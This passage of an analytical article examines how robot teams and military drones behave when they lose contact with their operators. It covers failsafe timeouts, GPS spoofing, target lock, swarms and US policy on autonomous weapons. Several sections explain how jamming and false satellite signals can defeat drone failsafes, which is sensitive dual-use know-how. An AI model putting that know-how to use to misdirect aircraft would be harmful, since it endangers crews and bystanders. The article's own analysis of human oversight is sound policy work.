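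If a teammate can get a fraction *q* of a lost robot's finds back to the base, the limit becomes *g* / (*g* + *n*(1 − *q*)). With *n* = 3 finds aboard, *g* = 0.5 and *q* = 10/22, it rises from 14% to 23%. However, one rescue does not establish a rate, and a team that sends a second robot towards the place where the first fell may lose both.

CoSTAR's drones had to return to the entrance to deliver what they recorded. They lacked the computing power to recognise objects in flight, so they stored their recordings on a removable drive that a team member had to collect. If a drone got stuck, the team lost everything it had recorded, even if it was near a relay. In the practice run, the only drone deployed got stuck after 60 metres.

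### An earlier study of recovering contact

Researchers had compared ways of regaining contact long before the contest. In *When Good Comms Go Bad* (2004), Ulam and Arkin simulated teams of two and four robots crossing two military training villages, each robot heading for its own goal. A robot that lost contact could retrace its path, go to the last known position of its nearest teammate, move towards open space, or climb. Ulam and Arkin ran 20 missions in each village for every combination of these four behaviours.

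In the control runs with two robots, both drove on after losing contact, and 95% of the robots reached their goals. When both headed for each other's last known position instead, 98% reached their goals, and contact returned in about half the time it took in the control runs. When both retraced their paths, contact also returned quickly, but only 34% reached their goals. The robots had often lost contact by passing a building on opposite sides, so they backed up until contact returned, set off again, and lost it behind the same building.

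With four robots, the share that reached their goals depended heavily on how many reacted. In the control runs it was 79%. The table gives the share when all the robots that reacted used the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | All four react | The cut-off robot and the one nearest the break react | Only the cut-off robot reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrace own path | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Go to nearest teammate's last position | 80% | 75% | 76% |
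| Seek open space | 10% | 24% | 79% |
| Climb | 10% | 14% | 67% |

Every behaviour except going to a teammate did much less harm when the rest of the team carried on. When one robot is lost, the others should usually carry on, at least if they have somewhere to go.

Ulam and Arkin expected larger teams to regain contact faster, because there are more robots to connect to, and reported a slight improvement in most cases. Their figures only partly support this. With a team of four, seven of the ten combinations of behaviours were faster than with a team of two when just the two robots at the break reacted, but only one was faster when all four reacted. More robots offer more chances of a link, but they must all be connected at the same time.

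They addressed this with a program that chose a behaviour to suit the surroundings and switched to another if the first took too long. For example, it sent a robot to climb only where there was a hill. Slightly more robots reached their goals with this program than in the control runs, and results were again best when only the cut-off robot reacted.

Backtracking served a different purpose in Louisville than in the simulation, so these results do not count against the rules used there. The simulated team was meant to maintain contact while it crossed the village, so a robot gained nothing by regaining contact and then losing it again. An underground robot that backtracks delivers its finds, after which losing contact again is acceptable. CoSTAR's data threshold suits this purpose well, because a robot that has just cleared its backlog has no reason to turn back at the same corner.

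### Working out what absent teammates know

Going to an out-of-contact teammate's last known position is a crude method, but it works while the position is recent. A teammate moving at half a metre a second could be 90 metres away after three minutes. NeBula's robots have more information because they merge their maps whenever they meet and keep the more recent data. A robot out of contact therefore has a record of what its teammates knew at the last meeting, including any relays they planned to drop.

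A planner could use that record to predict what the other robots will do. Suppose robots A and B merge maps at a fork, and a shared rule sends A left and B right. They can separate without another message because the rule and the map are common knowledge. If A then finds the left passage blocked, it has to consider what B believes as well as where B is. B still assumes A is exploring the left passage and will search there if A doesn't appear. Following B into the right passage would waste A's time, and leaving for a third passage would make A hard to find. A second rule agreed beforehand, such as returning to the fork when a passage is blocked, would keep A's movements predictable.

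The same reasoning affects when to report. A second report of the same object earns nothing, so *n* should count only finds that no teammate has already delivered. If each of three finds has a 40% chance of having been reported by another robot, *n* falls to 1.8 and the limit on risk rises from 14% to 22%. But a teammate that has been through this area may also have searched the passage ahead. If that also cuts *g* by 40%, to 0.3, the limit returns to 14%. The robot should therefore accept more risk only if its teammates have probably searched the area behind it but not the passage ahead.

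### What would differ with an enemy

Rock and distance blocked the radio in the cavern, and these obstacles did not move. A checkpoint that had a strong signal ten minutes earlier nearly always still had one, unless a relay failed or the network became congested. Retracing a path to regain contact is a good rule under those conditions. But a jammer can move or switch on behind the robot, as drone crews in Ukraine have to expect, and then there may be no signal on the way back either. An enemy could also remove the relays, or leave one in place and wait beside it for the robots that come to use it.

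No adversary in the contest was listening for the robots' transmissions or trying to lure them into a trap. The robots could therefore transmit as often as they liked, and their silence was easier to interpret. A robot that stopped reporting was out of range, stuck or broken, and sending another to look for it put only the second robot at risk.

The robots also did not have to check whether orders were genuine. The contest rules required each one to carry a radio-operated emergency stop, a sensible precaution around people. An opponent able to imitate that signal could have halted every ground robot within range and forced the drones to land.

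## Drones that lose their operators in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drone links. Many Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) craft, which a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official said most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. He named jamming as the main problem.

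The lost-link settings of military drones are mostly secret, but the manuals for common civilian autopilots describe the choices in detail.

### Noticing that the link has gone

A drone's receiver normally gets a steady stream of data from the pilot's transmitter. Betaflight's *Failsafe* describes how firmware for small FPV craft responds by default when that stream stops. After 100 milliseconds without valid data, the firmware registers a loss. It keeps the pilot's last stick positions until 300 milliseconds have passed, then centres the sticks and cuts the throttle to idle. If no data has arrived 1.5 seconds after the last good packet, the motors stop and the craft drops. A craft in level flight can fall about 7 metres during the 1.2 seconds at idle, which leaves little margin near the ground.

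Larger drones usually wait longer. Under ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a multicopter reacts after five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* gives a default of ten seconds, which the user can change to anything from 5 to 300. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers 100 metres in five seconds and 6 kilometres in 300 seconds.

The best timeout after a lost signal depends on what the drone does while it waits. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a drone under manual control follows the last known stick position until the timeout expires, so this timeout has to be short. The drone then hovers or circles for a second period while it waits for the pilot to reconnect. Crews can safely lengthen this second period for long flights on a patchy link.

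Some drones do not detect that they have lost the pilot's signal. According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, certain cheap receivers repeat the pilot's last commands when this happens. The autopilot cannot distinguish these from live commands, so a drone that was flying forward keeps flying forward. ArduPilot and Betaflight therefore prefer receivers that send nothing when they lose the signal.

An ArduPilot multicopter that has begun to return after losing its link keeps returning even if the link is restored, until the pilot selects another flight mode. This prevents it from switching back and forth on a weak signal, but it also means a jammer may need only a little over five seconds to turn a drone round.

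### When hovering, landing, returning and continuing fail

| Behaviour | Suitable conditions | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | A brief interruption | The jamming continues until the battery runs down |
| Land | Clear ground in friendly hands | The enemy holds the ground, or people are standing on it |
| Return | A safe route and a reliable position | The satellite position is missing or false |
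| Continue | A programmed route and a fixed target | The target moves, or higher command wants to cancel |
| Stop the motors | A cheap craft flying low over empty ground | There are people below, or the crew needs the craft back |

If a drone running PX4 software loses its satellite position while flying on autopilot, it tries to return home, which requires a valid position and a recorded home point. If it has only a local estimate of its movement, it lands, and if it has no such estimate, it descends. Multicopters running ArduPilot also land if they cannot use satellite positions. An enemy who jams both the control link and satellite navigation can therefore turn a programmed return into a landing on the spot, possibly within reach of the enemy's soldiers.

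Hovering is less risky if the drone keeps enough power to get home. The PX4 autopilot can compare the remaining flight time with the time needed for the return, and start back when the two are equal. A drone with ten minutes of battery and a six-minute flight home could then wait for four minutes, less a safety margin. This works only if someone has entered the battery's capacity, which the autopilot needs to estimate the remaining flight time.

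The options in the table suit a one-way attack drone poorly. Returning home means flying a warhead back to its own crew, and landing may give the enemy a working weapon. Continuing the mission seems better, but only if the drone can find the target without its pilot.

### False satellite signals

A drone that flies home by satellite navigation relies on its position estimate, so an enemy can misdirect it with false satellite signals, without forging any commands. Suppose jamming cuts the link when a drone is 4 kilometres east of its operator, and false signals put it 10 kilometres west of its true position. The autopilot calculates that the drone is 6 kilometres west of home and flies it 6 kilometres east. The drone lands 10 kilometres east of the operator, deeper in enemy territory, even though it followed its return procedure correctly. The enemy has to adjust the false signals as the drone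 moves. A sudden jump of 10 kilometres might look like an error, so a careful enemy would shift the position gradually.

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin tested false GPS signals on a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2012. The signals made the hovering drone appear to be climbing, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The test used civilian GPS signals, which are unencrypted. It showed that an outsider can move such a drone, but the team did not have to guide it all the way home.

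In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, and how it came down is still disputed. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that Iran had jammed the control link to force the drone onto autopilot, then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. The engineer's account is possible in principle, but military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, and the drone probably had inertial sensors as well. The intact airframe suggests a fairly gentle landing but does not show who or what caused it.

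A second satellite receiver offers limited protection. PX4 can raise an alarm if the positions from a drone's two receivers differ by more than 5 metres horizontally for two seconds. This should catch a faulty receiver, but two antennas on one small drone will usually pick up the same false signal and give matching positions. By default, the alarm is only a warning. If the owner has set the drone to return home in response, it may navigate using the incorrect position.

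When the enemy jams GPS, some Ukrainian drones can still follow a route by comparing camera images of the ground with stored satellite maps, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Business Insider article. This method should also resist false satellite signals, though it needs a clear view of recognisable ground.

GMLRS rockets, which are American-made and steer by satellite and inertial navigation, offer some evidence of what interference with navigation can do. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites data that the Ukrainian military gave to researchers from the British institute RUSI. The share of these rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023–24, and often to about 8% in 2025. Electronic warfare was a significant cause,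 but Russian air defences had also improved, and the figures do not separate the two.

### Fibre-optic cable and target lock

Crews can avoid radio jamming by controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unwinds as it flies. These cables have become so common that photographs show treetops draped with them, according to the Modern War Institute article on commander's intent. The drone can fly no farther than its cable reaches, and if the cable breaks, the drone is as isolated as a jammed one. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, described his work with AI-guided drones to CEPA, an American policy institute. According to CEPA's article, the simpler fibre-optic drones still dominate the battlefield.

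Target lock lets a radio-controlled drone finish its attack even if it loses the link to its pilot. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it, and software then follows the image and corrects the drone's course until impact. The Institute for the Study of War dates the Russian and Ukrainian push for drones with this kind of image recognition to at least mid-2023. The lock usually covers only the last several hundred metres, as UNITED24 Media reported in May 2026.

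A target lock is also useful when a drone loses its signal for reasons other than jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains in the 24 Канал report that the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the signal in a steep dive. With the lock, it can finish the attack after the signal drops.

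The drone strikes very soon after the human decision. The Hornet's cameras pick up targets at 300–500 metres on average, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives the drone's speed at impact as 200 kilometres an hour, at which the last 500 metres take nine seconds. A truck may turn in that time, and the software can follow it, but the wider situation will rarely change.

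The bigger danger is that the software locks onto the wrong target from the start. Volkov says trees confuse the software and it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic locks. Militarnyi also mentions Hornets that missed because the system did not account for small obstacles. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the software can tell a tank from a person. Telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remains unsolved.

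Accounts differ on how much the Hornet does without its operator. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Chicago told NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, that it detects targets, guides itself and strikes in fully automated modes. Zhluktenko says the operator makes the final choice of target. Both could be right if the software proposes targets and a person approves them, or if the drone has an automatic mode that crews seldom use. A drone that needs approval cannot begin a new attack after the link fails.

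### Hit rates and makers' claims

The most striking figure for target lock comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for about $70. He told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with the company's products, but he called the results preliminary. The Ukrainian official who gave the 2024 hit rates had predicted about 80% for AI-guided FPV drones.

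A lock can prevent only failures that happen after the pilot has seen the target. To raise the hit rate from 20% to 80%, it would have to save three-quarters of the drones that used to miss. This is possible, because Russian troops carry jammers on ordinary vehicles and in trenches, and a drone meets the strongest interference close to its target. But drones lost on the way and mechanical faults could then account for at most a quarter of the earlier misses. The brigade may also have gained better pilots or chosen easier targets over the same period. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

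Soldiers' accounts suggest that the additional guidance helps, but they don't measure how much. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex said that his crew could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without it. Chicago's unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week, but he also credits new tactics and other changes. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April 2026. More drones could explain that increase even if each one hit no more often than before.

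Longer flights also expose drones to dangers that a target lock does not protect against. RUSI's researchers found that only about 10% of strike drones get through Russian air defences to their targets.

### The raid on Russian air bases in June 2025

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's best-known use of drones that could continue without their operators, trucks carried hidden drones close to Russian air bases, and the drones then took off and attacked parked aircraft. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal continued along programmed routes and automatically hit their assigned targets. Yamada and Schaefer (2025) call the attack semi-autonomous in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*. They write that operators assigned the tasks and launched more than a hundred drones, while onboard software handled navigation and timing and kept the drones out of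 one another's way.

Neither account gives the number of drones that lost their signal or the share of those that hit anything. The raid is therefore fair evidence that Ukraine used drones able to finish a mission alone, but little evidence of how reliably they do so. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because a parked bomber does not move, its shape is distinctive, and no Ukrainian troops could enter a Russian air base during the flight.

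In a similar test later in western Ukraine, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car and the route to it, then sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which had to use them and its own camera to find the car. Light rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes. It eventually found the car without help from its operators, although they could have intervened at any moment, unlike a crew without a link. The Kyiv Independent, which describes the test, sees no chance of Ukraine soon letting its long-range drones choose their own targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities.

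### Small swarms under one operator

A swarm lets one person direct several drones, which reduces the crew needed but adds communication links that can fail. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, describes the systems in use by early 2026. Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, sends drones to a set area, where they circle and communicate by radio until the operator assigns them targets. Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when an operator found a target with a scout drone and two bombers attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions with Swarmer's software, though this figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

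Drones in a swarm need to track which targets the others have covered. Auterion, an American company, says that drones running its Nemyx software share this information by radio, and that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. Russia's V2U attack drones track each other by sight instead. Each has wings of a different colour, which shows its place in the order of attack. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over the first drone's target.

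Radio jamming does not stop drones from following each other by sight, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may wrongly move up the queue, and those behind it then move up too. Suppose four drones have four targets, and the third drone loses sight of the second and takes its target. The fourth then takes the third target, so two drones attack the second target and none attacks the fourth, although all four are still flying. A radio swarm could make the same mistake if it treated a jammed drone as a destroyed one.

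Some Ukrainian analysts think that mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because networks linking many drones are hard to scale. Russian commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow front on 13 March 2026. The Economist says only that swarms may have played a role. Many separate crews could have produced the same effect.

### Corbett's commander's intent for drones

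Target lock and programmed routes depend on a target that somebody has already chosen. Corbett (2025), in *Commander’s Intent for Machines*, proposes giving drones a version of commander's intent so that they can also search for targets after losing contact. The mission of his imaginary reconnaissance drone has five steps:

1. Before launch, the operators load a ranked list of enemy systems, the areas to search and, if useful, the positions of friendly forces.
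2. When jamming cuts the link, the drone flies to the search areas in order. If it has no GPS, it uses inertial sensors and a map that it builds from its surroundings.
3. Software compares objects in the video with the list.
4. If it finds a match, the drone calculates the object's coordinates from its own estimated position.
5. The drone flies back towards its operator until it can transmit, and the operator sends it out again with the same instructions or new ones.

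This solves part of the problem with a simple return, because the drone brings back something useful and does not need satellite signals that an enemy can fake. But flying straight towards the operator could lead the enemy to the crew, whom Russian drones are already hunting. If the crew has moved, the drone may find nobody there. An agreed meeting point away from the crew would reduce both risks.

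The ranking also does not determine when the drone should report, and Corbett gives no rule for this. If the drone finds the third system on the list in the first area, it can go back at once or look for the other two. The underground robots faced the same choice, but the backpacks they found did not move. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour will be more than 3 kilometres away after a ten-minute flight back, so this drone has more reason to report early.

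### When friendly troops move into the search area

Suppose a friendly platoon enters the second search area ten minutes after the drone loses contact. The friendly positions in the drone's memory are now out of date. Russia and Ukraine both use many Soviet-designed vehicles, so software that recognises vehicle types may match one of the platoon's vehicles to an entry on the list. The successful officers in Shattuck's study began by working out where friendly forces were, but the drone has no way to update the positions it stored.

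As long as the drone only reports, people can still catch the mistake, because they receive the coordinates before anyone fires and may know where the platoon has gone. This check is weaker if the drone's estimate of its own position has drifted. An error of 300 metres could put the reported position of the platoon's vehicle outside the area that headquarters has marked as friendly, and the artillery might then fire close to the vehicle.

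The check disappears if the drone's task is to destroy what it finds. Corbett leaves that case to existing US policy on autonomous weapons, but the threshold for continuing shows how soon an attack becomes too risky. If destroying an enemy vehicle is worth 1, hitting a friendly one −20, and holding fire 0, the drone should attack only when the chance that the vehicle is hostile exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. Even if the drone recognizes vehicle types perfectly, a 1% chance each minute that friendly troops have moved in brings the chance that the vehicle is hostile below that threshold after about five minutes. At the same rate, the chance that friendly troops move in during the nine seconds of a Hornet's final dive is about 0.15%.

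Corbett's drone therefore needs limits as well as tasks. An article co-written by the retired US general David Petraeus, and summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, recommends that commanders specify forbidden actions, geographic boundaries, time limits and conditions for aborting. In this example, permission to attack could lapse five minutes after the last contact, while permission to search and report continued. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would fly only about 8 kilometres in that time, so crews could not use it with this limit to attack distant targets.

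Even with such limits, the drone would lack the part of commander's intent that explains why the mission matters. Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part to turn into instructions for a machine. For example, a ground force might want the enemy guns found because it plans to cross a river, then cancel the crossing while the drone is away. An officer who saw the troops leaving the bank might realise that the search had lost its purpose. The drone would search every area on its list, and if it found nothing, no step in Corbett's sequence would send it back to where it could receive new orders. A fixed return time, whether or not it had found the guns, would at least limit how long it searched.

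## The United States rule for weapons that lose contact

In the US armed forces, a commander cannot decide alone what an armed drone may attack after it loses contact. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for weapons that do part of their work without an operator. Its first edition had a clause on weapons that lose contact, which the department removed when it rewrote the directive in 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update.

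The directive is internal policy, not a statute. It binds the parts of the department that design, buy, test and use such weapons, and lawyers check separately that each weapon complies with the law of war. It does not apply to unarmed craft, cyber operations, mines, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example by wire. It therefore does not cover Corbett's reconnaissance drone as long as the drone carries no weapon.

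### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank potential targets, decide when to fire, and guide the weapon to the target. Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the later edition drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

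By these definitions, a drone that finishes its attack on a truck the pilot has marked is semi-autonomous. So is a "fire and forget" missile, although its seeker may find the target only after launch, when nobody can check it. The crew has to fire it so that only the targets they selected are likely to be in the seeker's view.

The phrase "specific groups of targets" caused confusion for years. If it covered every tank of a certain model, a drone could search alone for hours and still count as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) rules this out. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original edition, calls this the most significant clarification in the new one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Corbett's drone searches for types of enemy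 system, so an armed version that attacked whatever matched its list would be autonomous.

Both editions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve every attack. A commander can exercise that judgement before launch by choosing the area, time and kind of target. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on US defences against small drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". If Pelini were right, no weapon could attack a new target after its link failed.

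### What the 2012 clause required

The clause applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. Designers had to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select and attack anything that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

Suppose a drone's operator marks one tank in a column and the link then fails. The drone is still allowed to attack that tank. If the tank disappears into a wood, the drone is not allowed to switch to the next one, even if both are the same model, unless the operator had selected the whole column.

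The clause was probably meant to rule out a fallback mode in which a drone selects targets itself once it loses contact with its operator. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already seems to exclude this, because such a weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. But heavy jamming makes the mode tempting, because a drone without it may achieve nothing.

The clause still left a good deal open:

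- **How long a selection lasts.** A drone could attack a truck an hour after the operator marked it, when civilians might be driving it. Only a separate rule, that attacks should finish in the time the commander intended, stood in the way.
- **When communications count as degraded.** Civilian autopilots react to a lost link after anything from a tenth of a second to five minutes, and the clause gave no figure.
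- **What the drone should do instead.** Hovering, returning and crashing all complied.
- **Forged selections.** An enemy who imitated the operator could mark a friendly vehicle while the link seemed to work perfectly. Another paragraph told designers to minimise loss of control to unauthorised parties, but left the method to them.

The biggest exception was for weapons approved as autonomous, which the clause did not cover. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The 2012 edition offered the same route to semi-autonomous weapons that fell outside its standard policies, so even a drone that broke the clause could apply for approval. A semi-autonomous weapon therefore had to comply with the clause to avoid the senior review.

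There is little evidence of how strict that review was. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. Asked the same question in January 2023, a defence official would not comment on individual weapons.

### What changed in 2023

The later edition has no clause on lost communications. Several of its other provisions cover some of the same ground.

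| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft loses contact | It must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| A weapon has both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes | No explicit rule | Senior review, unless an exemption applies |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| An attack cannot stay within its limits | Stop, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
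| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Request to waive the senior review | From all three reviewing officials | From any one of four officials |

The rule on modes is the closest substitute for the missing clause. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. A drone that started choosing its own targets whenever the link failed would have such a mode. Scharre explains the new wording this way and gives the Patriot air defence system as an example of a weapon with several modes. He does not mention the missing clause, presumably because he was commenting only on the changes he thought most important.

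He seems to be right about deliberate fallback modes, which needed senior approval before 2023 and still do. The editions differ more on accidents. Under the 2012 edition, a drone that lost its link and then picked a new target because of a software fault would have broken a specific design rule. Under the 2023 edition, the same event is a "failure", a term whose listed causes include communications degradation, jamming and spoofing. Designers have to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which under the definition does not mean the lowest possible risk.

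The new limit on area is useful when a weapon loses contact, because the weapon can check it without help. If an operator allows a drone ten minutes inside a valley and the link fails after three, the drone may continue there for another seven. If the attack would take longer, the drone has to stop or obtain operator input, and without a link it can only stop. The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters here, although it may have been meant only to tidy the wording. A drone that requested input and received no answer would arguably have satisfied the old wording, but it would not satisfy the new one.

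However, losing the link does not by itself end an attack. A geographic limit also does little good if false satellite signals cause the drone's navigation system to show it in the valley when it is somewhere else.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. In the 2012 version of the rule, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have every weapon's legality reviewed.

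### Supervised weapons without a supervisor

Defensive weapons raise a harder problem than the one the old clause dealt with. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Both editions exempt some of these weapons from senior review, mainly for defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. The exempt weapons may target objects but not people.

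In 2012 the exemption covered only bases and vehicles with people on them. Scharre points out that those people had physical control of the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new edition also exempts weapons that are placed away from the base they defend, and weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and ships. By his reading, the department can now put an air defence system such as Aegis on an unmanned ship without special approval.

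On that ship, supervision depends entirely on the link. If jamming cuts it, the weapon can still fire and nobody can stop it. The 2012 clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not have prevented this, but three senior officials would have had to approve the arrangement. The definition of a supervised weapon concerns how the weapon is designed, which weakens the argument that a weapon beyond its operator's reach no longer counts as supervised and has to cease fire. An enemy could also easily sink a ship that stopped defending itself whenever someone jammed it.

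### The update due in September 2026

Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was therefore 3 September. The update must account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", wording that could justify either tighter or looser rules for a weapon out of contact.

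No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) does not mention one, but this is weak evidence because the article is about the timetable for setting up a new drone warfare headquarters. The Pentagon may also have finished a new text without publishing it. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 edition still applies, without the 2012 clause, though a new edition could restore it.

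The department recently changed related rules without announcing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report on the unpublished document. The doctrine also states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. Human monitoring needs a working link just as human approval does, so anyone who fields such systems will have to decide what the systems may do when monitoring stops.

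The Pentagon may also change its definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for an update. If the Pentagon moves the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, it will change which ones need senior review, whatever it does about lost communications.

### Losing permission and getting it back

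Both editions deal mainly with what a weapon may do when conditions get worse. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, focuses more on what happens when they improve. His article for the Modern War Institute is about a weapon's *permission state*, the set of actions its software may take at a given moment without new human input. He distinguishes this from legal authority, which only commanders and operators have.

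His example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Its link drops, its satellite position becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the drone receives a clean satellite position. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission immediately after a single good reading, which an enemy who knows this can supply.

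Oktenli therefore proposes different rules for losing and regaining permissions: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon should lose a permission as soon as a necessary condition fails. To regain it, the weapon should need good evidence that has lasted for some time, confirmation from an independent source, a fresh decision by the operator, or some combination of these. He declines to set one figure for all weapons.

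Designers would first have to write down what must be true before the weapon may take each kind of action. An attack might depend on the target's identity, a reliable position, the distance from protected sites and the operator's status, while navigation might need much less. A restored permission would also be valid only for the evidence it was based on, so the weapon would have to meet the conditions again if the target track or the version of the software's model changed before the shot. This applies the idea of freshness to the weapon's own permissions, since a permission that was sound a minute ago may be as misleading as an old order sent again.

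Engineers already use uneven thresholds to stop machines switching back and forth, as CoSTAR did with the two data limits for its underground robots. ArduPilot's rule that only the pilot can call off a return home is a simple case of requiring fresh operator input. Neither example involved a weapon, and Oktenli reports no trial of his own scheme. He argues that existing policy allows for it. A newer testing manual calls for trials under electronic attack, but it does not explicitly require testers to record how a weapon's permissions change during the attack, which Oktenli wants them to plot.

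### Five seconds of jamming, five seconds clear

The recovery rule has to work under intermittent jamming. If a jammer repeatedly transmits for five seconds and then stops for five, the weapon loses permission to attack the moment each burst begins.

| Clean time needed to regain permission | Permission in each ten-second cycle | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple threshold) | 5 seconds | 50% |
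| 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 20% |
| 30 seconds | None | 0% |

Permission returns six times a minute with the simple threshold, but never with the thirty-second rule, because each burst resets the count before it gets past five.

Suppose the weapon needs four seconds to aim and fire after regaining permission. With the simple threshold, it can attack in every gap, but the three-second rule leaves it only two seconds, which is too short. If the gap lasts *g* seconds and an attack takes *a*, no attack fits when the required clean time is longer than *g* − *a*, but this is hard to guarantee because the enemy chooses *g*.

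An enemy might time the gap so that the weapon regains permission when a decoy is in view, or when a vehicle from the weapon's own side is passing and the drone still has its own position wrong.

A long wait protects better against a bad signal that passes checks by chance than against deliberate deception. If a bad signal has a 90% chance of passing each one-second check, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing thirty in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But a steady false signal that passes the first check will probably pass all the others, so its chance of passing all thirty stays close to 90%. In that case, evidence from a different kind of sensor, such as a camera that recognises the ground below, is more useful than a longer wait.

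### An enemy who jams to stay safe

One objection to withdrawing permission under jamming is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam all the time, so the weapons overhead will never attack.

Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full permission on poor evidence does not defeat the jamming but only "converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that the weapon lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. A drone no longer permitted to attack could still navigate, track a target, pass on data or return. A weapon could also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed about them.

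This makes jamming less useful, but jamming still protects the gun. A drone that follows the gun and reports its position may help someone else destroy it if the report gets through, but the drone itself is no threat to the gun while the jamming lasts.

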